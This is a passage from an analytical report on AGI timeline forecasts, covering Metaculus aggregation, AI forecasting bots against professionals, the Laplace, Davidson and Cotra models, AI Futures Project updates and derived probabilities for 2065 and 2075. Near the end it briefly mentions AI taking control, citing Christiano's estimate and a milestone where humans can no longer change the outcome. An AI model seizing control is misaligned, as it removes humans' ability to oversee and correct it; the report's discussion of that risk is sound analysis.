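Metaculus then combines everyone's latest curve into a single community prediction, using a weighted median for yes-or-no questions and a weighted average of the curves for dates. To favour recent forecasts, it orders forecasters from the least recent update to the most recent and gives the person in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 2,000 forecasters, the latest 200 carry about 90 percent of the weight. This keeps the date current when there is news, but the large number of forecasters is misleading because the headline date mostly reflects the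 views of those who updated recently. Big AI announcements are also likely to attract forecasters who are excited about AI.

On the "strong" AGI question, the median date has moved steadily earlier:

| When people made the forecast | Median date for AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | around 2070 | 50 years |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years |

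(The 2020 figure is approximate and comes from the 80,000 Hours review.)

Forecasts should change when there is news, but the direction of the change shouldn't be predictable. If forecasters in 2022 expected the crowd to soon give AGI by 2035 a much higher probability, they should have raised their own immediately. When a forecast keeps moving in one direction, either the news has repeatedly been surprising or the crowd has been slow to learn from it. Some XPT participants argued in 2022 that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI, but its forecasters have since moved their date for AGI ten years closer. This doesn't prove that their earlier date of 2040 was too late, because AI still hasn't passed the tests and the latest date could also be wrong.

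The trend can't be extended to show that AGI is even closer than the crowd thinks, because the people forecasting changed as well as the forecasts, and a date three years away can't move 15 years earlier without falling in the past.

### Can AI systems do the forecasting?

AI systems can now forecast too. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best forecasting bots with a team of its professional forecasters, who have strong records on the site. In the summer 2026 comparison, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

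| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. A score of −20 means roughly that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of −0.26 means the two probabilities were practically the same.

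A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and the professionals took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten. This supports Cooke's idea that a few forecasters with good records can do better than a crowd, at least on questions where such records exist.

The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test in summer 2026. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, so the models weren't compared with people forecasting today. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where professionals and bots forecast the same new questions.

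None of these tests includes a question like whether AGI will arrive by 2065. All 297 questions in the spring 2026 comparison were about events that would be settled within about five months (Metaculus, 2026). A bot can do well on such questions by reading the news quickly and knowing how often similar things happen. A forecast of AGI by 2065 can't draw on either, because there is no news from that year yet and nothing like AGI has happened before.

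*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that testers can only rank forecasters against one another, because a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. A bot that matches professionals on short-range questions might match them on AGI too, but nobody has established that the professionals forecast AGI well. The bots have also had access to the surveys, the Metaculus dates and the arguments about them, so a bot's forecast that agrees with the experts may only repeat what they wrote.

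AI systems' forecasts about AGI also call for caution because several of the main questions are conditional, meaning they ask what will happen if something else happens first. The question about HLMI assumes that nothing disrupts science, and the second half of LEAP's question is also conditional. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best people.

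Alexander also finds that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Early in the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

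## Do models of AI progress give firmer dates?

Unlike surveys and panels, numerical models calculate their dates from measurable things, such as years of research or the price of computing, so their reasoning is easier to check. But the date from each of the best-known models also depends heavily on at least one number that nobody has measured.

### Counting the years without AGI

The simplest model, from the 2021 Open Philanthropy report, counts the years since 1956 in which nobody has built AGI. It starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events about which we know almost nothing. The rule assumes that AGI has the same unknown chance of arriving each year, and at first treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The 2 is there because the starting assumption has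 the same effect as having already seen two years, one with a success and one with a failure, before the research began.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the report, applied this rule to AGI. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given researchers a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

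His solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability and writes as 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year becomes 1/(*N* + *n*). To find the chance of failing for *m* more years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … = (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

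Almost everything cancels, because each denominator is also the next numerator. The chance of success within *m* years is then *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

At the end of 2026, *n* is 70. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300, which gives 39/408, or about 10 percent, by 2065. Other choices give very different answers:

| First-trial probability | By 2065 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 35% | 41% |
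| 1/100 | 19% | 22% |
| 1/300 | 10% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 4% | 4% |

In this version, no first-trial probability gives a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2075. Even Laplace's rule, which starts from an unrealistically high probability, reaches only 41 percent. This is because each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next year, whereas a forecast of 30 percent by 2065 and 60 percent by 2075 requires the yearly chance to rise sixfold after 2065.

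Counting effort instead of years can raise the estimate. Davidson also tried treating each percentage increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing used to train the largest systems, as one attempt. His central estimate for 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent for research and 15 percent for computing. His final figures, which combine the three and include a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, are 8 percent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). His central figures for 2065 and 2075, as seen from 2020, must therefore lie between 8 and 20 percent.

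Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. He listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and noted that a famous unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and set the weights in the final mixture by intuition.

The model is more useful for showing how little the long wait for AGI should lower our estimates. After 70 years without success, a starting estimate of 1/300 per year would fall only to 1/370. The fact that nobody has built AGI yet is therefore not enough reason to think it very unlikely this century. In 2021 Davidson thought his figures for the next few years were too high because the model ignored AI's actual abilities, which were still far from AGI. Given the progress since then, this omission probably now makes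 the figures too low.

### How much computing would it take?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its model estimates how much computing it would take to train such an AI, and when somebody could afford that much.

Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computing would be needed. Her low estimate, roughly 10²⁴ operations, is the amount of calculation a brain does between birth and adulthood. Her high estimate, roughly 10⁴¹, is the amount done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She put most of the weight on estimates in between, for training an artificial network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain. These weights give a probability for each amount of computing.

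Whether a project can afford enough computing depends on its budget, the price of computing and the quality of its algorithms, since better algorithms need less computing for the same result. Cotra forecast all three, then calculated the probability of transformative AI by 2050 as the probability that it would need no more computing than a large project could afford that year.

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the date is. Suppose a project could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020, and that this amount, allowing for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two or three years:

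| Operations needed | Date if growth is tenfold every 3 years | Date if growth is tenfold every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2038 | 2032 |
| 10³⁴ | 2050 | 2040 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2071 | 2054 |

(In Cotra's model, growth eventually slows because no project can spend more than a small share of the economy.)

The 2020 report gave about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that these were close to her own views, but that she would have given "meaningfully different numbers" on different days or if someone had framed the question differently. By 2022 her personal estimates were 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Her estimates changed partly because she had begun to picture a somewhat lower bar for what counts as transformative AI.

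In the revised figures, the yearly chance of transformative AI falls over time, the opposite of the 30/60 forecast. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, they imply a chance of about 6 percent a year until 2040 and about 2 percent a year in the decade after that. A model based on computing can easily produce such a fall, because budgets can't keep growing so quickly. If AI hasn't become transformative by the time that growth slows, its chance of doing so in each later year is lower.

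The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objections Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews, argued that the brain is a bad guide. AI doesn't work the way a brain does, so we can learn little about how much calculation one needs from how much the other does. This objection is strong against any exact figure, but it matters less if the brain only helps to set an upper limit, which is how Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, uses the report. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful.

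The other problem is that people who accept the whole framework can still get very different dates from it. Hadshar reports that replacing some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts by the XPT superforecasters, while keeping her estimate of the computing needed, lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from about 50 percent to about 20 percent. The chance by 2100 is then only 61 percent. Someone else replaced each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with one they considered more plausible and got a median of around 2030.

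Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits Cotra with being right that larger models and more computing would bring the current boom. But it finds her date no longer plausible, and puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The structure of her model held up better than her assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two or three years. Algorithms have improved considerably faster than that.

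### Extrapolating from programming

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that by July 2026 was unfolding at about 75 percent of the predicted speed, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Its model ignores the brain and extrapolates from what AI can already do. It forecasts several milestones, none of which is AGI as the surveys define it:

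- An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work.

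The last of these is closest to AGI. It sets a higher standard for desk work than LEAP does but requires no manual skill, so it could arrive long before HLMI.

The original model relied on the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI model with a one-hour time horizon at 80 percent reliability succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Forecasters need to know how fast the horizon is doubling and how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Suppose the horizon is one hour today, doubles every five and a half months and has to reach three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That takes 12.6 doublings, or nearly six years. If it doubles every four months and one working year is enough, it takes under four years.

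Those are roughly the changes that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, made in the spring. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that he shortened the doubling time because METR's new measurements showed faster growth. He cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling time comes from data, but no measurement shows that one year is the right horizon.

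By August the group was looking for a better method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, and the sharpness of the bend can change the date enormously. The group therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

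The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, so the gain was 1. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19, and that the gain was doubling every five months:

log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

That gives May 2028. But estimates of current uplift varied widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an Automated Coder in September 2027, and 1.04 gives one in spring 2030. Kokotajlo chose 2 after weighing several sources. Staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues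 who felt it was longer.

The published medians for an Automated Coder moved earlier twice during the year:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November the group revised its views again, less than three months after its last update. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Eighty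 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used that figure of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group. They then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They looked for what had gone wrong in the old model but reached no firm conclusion.

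This is a very large change to base mainly on one report. If AI accounted for 40 percent of the acceleration instead of 80, the speed-up would be about 1.4, and with METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration it would be less than 1.1. METR concluded that faster growth in training computing couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that computing for experiments, rather than training, is a likely cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

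Tadepalli's other objection matters more for AGI. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect AGI to take decades mostly doubt that automating AI research would soon lead to AGI. They think AI will still lack data from other kinds of work, however good it becomes at improving itself. METR's report gives them no reason to think otherwise.

Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33, or about five doublings, would put the real horizon only 20 months behind. But Naam finds that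 OpenAI's real horizon has also been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay would keep getting longer.

### Independent evidence, or expert opinion again?

Sarma and colleagues count surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models as independent methods. They argue that because all three have moved towards earlier dates, the shift is stronger evidence than a change in any one of them. Models do contain information that surveys don't. Readers can look up the price of computing, and when a forecast fails they can often find the faulty number. Modellers can also learn from their models. The person who got 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet said that working with it had changed their intuitions, and denied having started with a date and looked for numbers to fit it.

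In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date for an Automated Coder, even though he had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results. But all those guesses came from one person with one general view of AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift parameters.

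The people behind the different methods also know one another's work. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, and Cotra both commented on Davidson's report before publication, and Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments on theirs. The AI Futures Project counts the predictions of researchers at AI companies as a small piece of evidence for its own dates. These links aren't improper, but they make agreement between the methods weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be. Models can still disagree. Davidson and Cotra, working for the same funder at about the same time, gave 8 and 15 percent by 2036. Their long-range figures were much further apart, with Davidson giving 20 percent by 2100 for AGI and Cotra giving 50 percent by 2050 for transformative AI.

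The models depend on judgement even more for 2065 and 2075 than for the next few years. If a model predicts an Automated Coder around 2030, its probability for 2065 mostly reflects how likely that prediction is to be badly wrong. Brendan Halstead's version in August gave nearly a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80 percent, which roughly doubled the chance of a longer wait. Lifland also allowed for mistakes in the model and a shortage of data, and his final forecast left a 10 percent chance that even an Automated Coder won't arrive until after October 2070. All of these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down.

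## What do existing forecasts imply for 2065 and 2075?

Very few forecasters give a probability for 2065 or 2075. Most stop at 2050 or skip to 2100, and some name only the year in which AGI becomes more likely than not. To compare them with a forecast of 30 percent by 2065 and 60 percent by 2075, we have to estimate the missing probabilities from the forecasts they did give, and the results depend somewhat on the method we use.

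### Working out LEAP's figures

LEAP's forecast from spring 2026 is the most recent one from a large expert panel. The Forecasting Research Institute reported an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives, chances of 25, 50 and 75 percent by 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying each of the last three by 80 percent gives the overall probabilities:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
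- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The year 2075 lies beyond the last of these points, so it needs a curve. A Weibull curve is a common choice for waiting times, such as how long a machine part lasts before it fails. It gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

1 − e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The scale, *λ*, sets how spread out the curve is over time. The hazard rate is constant if the shape, *k*, is 1 and rises over time if *k* is larger. A curve that starts at the end of 2026, with a shape of 1.43 and a scale of 31 years, passes through all three of LEAP's conditional points. It reaches 85 percent by 2075, and 80 percent of that is 68 percent. The curve puts about 3 percent of its probability after 2100, which LEAP's condition rules out. Rescaling the probabilities to remove that 3 percent raises the 2075 figure to 70 percent, so a fair estimate is 68 to 70 percent.

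A bigger weakness is that the 80 percent and the dates are both medians, and the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. Three invented panelists show the problem:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2065, if before 2100 | By 2065 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Gus | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Hal | 50% | 90% | 45% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80 and 75 percent, which multiply to 60 percent, but the median of the last column is only 48 percent. The two methods would agree if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, so that those more confident that AGI will come also expected it sooner. Real panelists probably lean that way, which would make the error smaller than in this example, but checking this would require their individual answers.

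LEAP's superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a midpoint of 2047. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', their probability is about 65 percent by 2065 and 72 percent by 2075.

### Filling the gaps in older forecasts

In the 2022 tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a 20.5 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and a 74.8 percent chance by 2100. A straight line between the two points gives 37 percent by 2065 and 48 percent by 2075. If the yearly chance is instead constant after 2050, it must be about 2.3 percent for the probability of no AGI to fall from 79.5 to 25.2 percent by 2100, which gives 44 percent by 2065 and 55 percent by 2075. A Weibull curve started in 2022 gives about 39 and 50 percent.

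The same two methods work for other forecasts that give probabilities for years before 2065 and after 2075. One comes from Samotsvety, a group of especially successful superforecasters who, according to 80,000 Hours, have engaged much more deeply with AI than most. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety put the chance of AGI at 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 percent who can consult experts.

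In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of AI cheaply replacing human labor by 2070. Their probability should be slightly lower for 2065 and slightly higher for 2075.

In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The usual waiting-time curves fitted to these two points pass 90 percent before 2065. This conversion is the least reliable one, because two points so close to the present are weak evidence of how many forecasters think AGI may never come.

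The table lists the main forecasts by date. S marks a figure the source states, and D marks one derived from the source's other figures. A range shows only how much a derived figure varies with the method used to derive it.

| Who and when | What counts | Main condition | By 2065 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | Science continues undisrupted | 79–84% D | 90% S |
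| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | – | 37% S | 49% S |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Enough affordable computing for transformative AI | – | 56–59% D | 62–66% D |
| Davidson's model, 2021 | AGI | None by 2020 | 13–14% D | 15–16% D |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | – | 37–44% D | 48–55% D |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | – | 57–63% D | 65–71% D |
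| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | A list of tests ("advanced AI") | – | 54–59% D | 61–72% D |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022–23 | Cheap AI replaces human labor | – | 11–12% D | 14–16% D |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | – | 68–70% D | 72–74% D |
| ESPAI, 2023, mean | HLMI: every task | Science continues undisrupted | 65% D | 70% D |
| ESPAI, 2023, mean | FAOL: every occupation | – | 28% D | 33% D |
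| ESPAI, 2023, median | HLMI and FAOL pooled | Mixed | 40% D | 52% D |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | A list of tests, including robotics | – | Over 90% D | Over 90% D |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AI can do desk work | – | 60% D | 68–70% D |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | As above | – | 65% D | 72% D |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No deliberate slowdown | At least 35–65% D | At least 35–65% D |

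(The last row is only a lower limit, because the group's 35 to 65 percent is for the period before 2028.)

Every row from before 2025 shows what forecasters believed at the time. Several of them, including Cotra and Eli Lifland (one of Samotsvety's leaders), have since moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

### A narrow curve around 2072

Several forecasts in the table come near 30 percent by 2065 or 60 percent by 2075, but none comes near both. To see why, we can fit a Weibull curve to these two probabilities, starting at the end of 2026 as for LEAP. The curve has a shape of 4.1 and a scale of 50 years, and it reaches 50 percent in about 2072. It gives AGI only about a 0.5 percent chance by 2040 and 5 percent by 2050, but more than 99 percent by 2100.

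| | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/60 pair | 2063 | 2072 | 2080 |
| LEAP experts | 2042 | 2057 | late 2080s |
| XPT superforecasters (Bostrom) | 2053–54 | 2070–77 | 2100 |

The middle half of the pair's probability spans 17 years, compared with about 45 for each of the panels. The panels' figures are median answers, which roughly describe a typical panelist, so disagreement within the panels doesn't explain why their curves are wider. Someone who holds the 30/60 view is therefore much surer of the date than a typical panelist was.

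The hazard rates also differ. Doubling the time since 2026 raises the yearly chance by about a third on LEAP's conditional curve, but makes it nearly nine times as high on the pair's curve. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2065, LEAP's overall figures imply about a 21 percent chance in the following decade, compared with the pair's 43 percent.

The forecasts closest to 30 percent by 2065 and 60 percent by 2075 are those of the XPT superforecasters on the Bostrom question, the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 and the pooled ESPAI curve. Each is 7 to 14 points higher for 2065 and 5 to 12 points lower for 2075. The year in which the 30 and 60 percent forecast would reach 50 percent is also similar to that in older surveys. Hadshar lists three, published between 2017 and 2019, in which researchers gave something like HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2060, 2061 and 2068. A forecast of 30 and 60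 percent would have looked fairly ordinary then, apart from its narrow range of likely dates.

Among the forecasts from 2026, LEAP comes closest to the pair, but it reaches 30 percent in about 2044 and 60 percent in 2065, which is two decades and one decade earlier. Metaculus and the AI Futures Project are much earlier still, while Davidson's model and the superforecasters' direct answers about replacing human labor are later than the pair.

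Changing the definition can matter more than changing the group. On the Bostrom question, the XPT superforecasters' answers imply a 42 to 50 percent chance by 2070, compared with their 13 percent for cheap AI replacing human labor. They gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The groups answering these questions were not identical, but the overlap was large. So the pair could come from someone who largely agrees with LEAP about desk work but has a more demanding definition of AGI, though the pair would still be unusually precise about when the remaining abilities will arrive.

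### Disagreement and doubt

The ranges in the table come from people who often had the same evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP forecasts comes from disagreement among experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. They measured this across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves that asked for ranges. The panel's AGI question came later, so its split could be different.

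For example, the split is even when one expert's forecast for an event centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. Pooled, their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 14 years. If we learned which expert to trust, it would fall only to 10. Ending all disagreement between LEAP's experts would likewise narrow the combined spread by only about 30 percent.

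Profession explains very little of the disagreement. *Introducing LEAP* compares the panel's professions two at a time on each question with a clear direction for AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons show a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Employees of AI companies weren't clearly more optimistic than academic economists.

Sarma and colleagues sort the substantive disagreements into three: whether current approaches can reach AGI, how quickly AI's abilities will then grow, and how quickly AI will change the economy. (Language models drafted most of the text of their review, so it is more useful as a guide to other research than as evidence.)

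### Are current methods enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, published a survey of AI researchers. About three quarters of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, AGI will probably require at least one new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when that will come.

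Todd made the opposite case in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, where he argued that four things were improving AI at once: training larger models on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models longer to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. He expected all four to keep working until at least 2028, and noted that a new source of progress had appeared every couple of years.

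So far he has been right. AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. These results are strong evidence against any prediction from early 2025 that current methods would soon stall.

It is weaker evidence against the researchers in the survey. They were asked about AGI, and mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check many of the answers. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from each result, while it may take a year to see how a manager's decision turned out, and even then people may disagree. The survey's wording also lets both sides claim they were right. If AGI arrives through longer thinking and reinforcement learning, one researcher will call that scaling and another will call it the missing new idea.

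The XPT participants had a similar argument in 2022. Those who forecast late dates said that general ability was hard to achieve, and others cited Gato in reply, a DeepMind model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. Participants also sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same consideration. Some expected wars to slow AI down, while others expected wars to speed it up by starting an arms race.

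### Will AI research automate itself?

Many of the earliest dates depend on AI taking over AI research. If AI systems can design their own successors, each generation may arrive faster than the last, and AGI could follow within a few years. Lifland and colleagues expect something like this, and they cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the process.

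Even automated research may run into limits. A heading in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report as arguing that "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" after AI has taken over research, because some work has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a project has to be done one step after another, even an unlimited number of researchers can't finish it more than ten times as fast. The data shortage Tadepalli mentions could also leave AI that does research with little to learn from about nursing or running a factory. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical of AI improving itself.

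This dispute could account for much of the range in the table. Suppose that AGI has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year by ordinary progress, and that automated research might also bring it by 2035:

| Chance that automated research brings AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2065 | AGI by 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 39% |
| 10% | 39% | 45% |
| 50% | 66% | 69% |
| 80% | 86% | 88% |

In this invented example, people who agree about ordinary progress can still differ by more than 50 points for 2065. But their disagreement about automated research can't produce the 30/60 pair. The more weight someone puts on automated research, the less the probability rises between 2065 and 2075, because most of the probability has already built up by 2035. Even someone who rules out automated research gets a rise of only 7 points. A rise of 30 points requires a reason to expect AGI in that decade in particular.

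### Would anyone notice in the economy?

People also disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, which affects forecasts whenever the definition of AGI includes economic change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters to forecast the economy if AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of AI's economic effects rather than of how fast AI will progress.

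In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists still expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent in that case, and they expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. Their reasons for expecting the economy to stay close to past trends included slow adoption, regulation and infrastructure shortages.

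An economist with these views could give AGI a high probability by 2065 under LEAP's definition and a very low one under a definition that requires explosive growth. This may partly explain why the XPT superforecasters gave such different answers for 2070.

### The dates people give in public

Company leaders and commentators usually name a date without a probability. The four company leaders' statements below come from *Introducing LEAP*, and the rest come from the people themselves or from Mowshowitz.

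| Who | When they said it | What they expect | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person ("increasingly likely") | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI ("probably") | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities ("maybe") | 2030 to 2035 |
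| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (likely) | End of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (a little under 50%) | End of 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 |

Musk's date has passed, and at the end of 2025 AI still couldn't do everything a capable person could. The other dates haven't passed yet, though Amodei's has little more than a year left.

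These statements are hard to compare because they are about different milestones. Mowshowitz lists several that people may mean when they give their "timeline", from AI taking over AI research to the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, mainly discusses the risk of AI taking control, which he thinks could happen within 6 to 12 months. None of the forecasts define AGI that way, although it would be surprising if an AI much weaker than AGI could take control.

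Sceptics are less likely to give a date. Tadepalli argues that superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, and Naam questions whether a takeoff would be sudden, but someone could accept both arguments and still expect AGI by 2040. The public argument in late 2026 is mostly about whether the next few years will bring superhuman AI. If the sceptics are right, the earliest dates are wrong, but that gives no particular support to 2065 or 2075.

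## How accurate have AI forecasts been since 2016?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2065 yet, but the groups that make such forecasts also predicted nearer events in AI, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Most groups expected AI to improve at mathematics, programming and exam questions more slowly than it did. Their mistakes about robots, driverless cars and jobs have mostly been in expecting change too soon.

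### ESPAI's milestones

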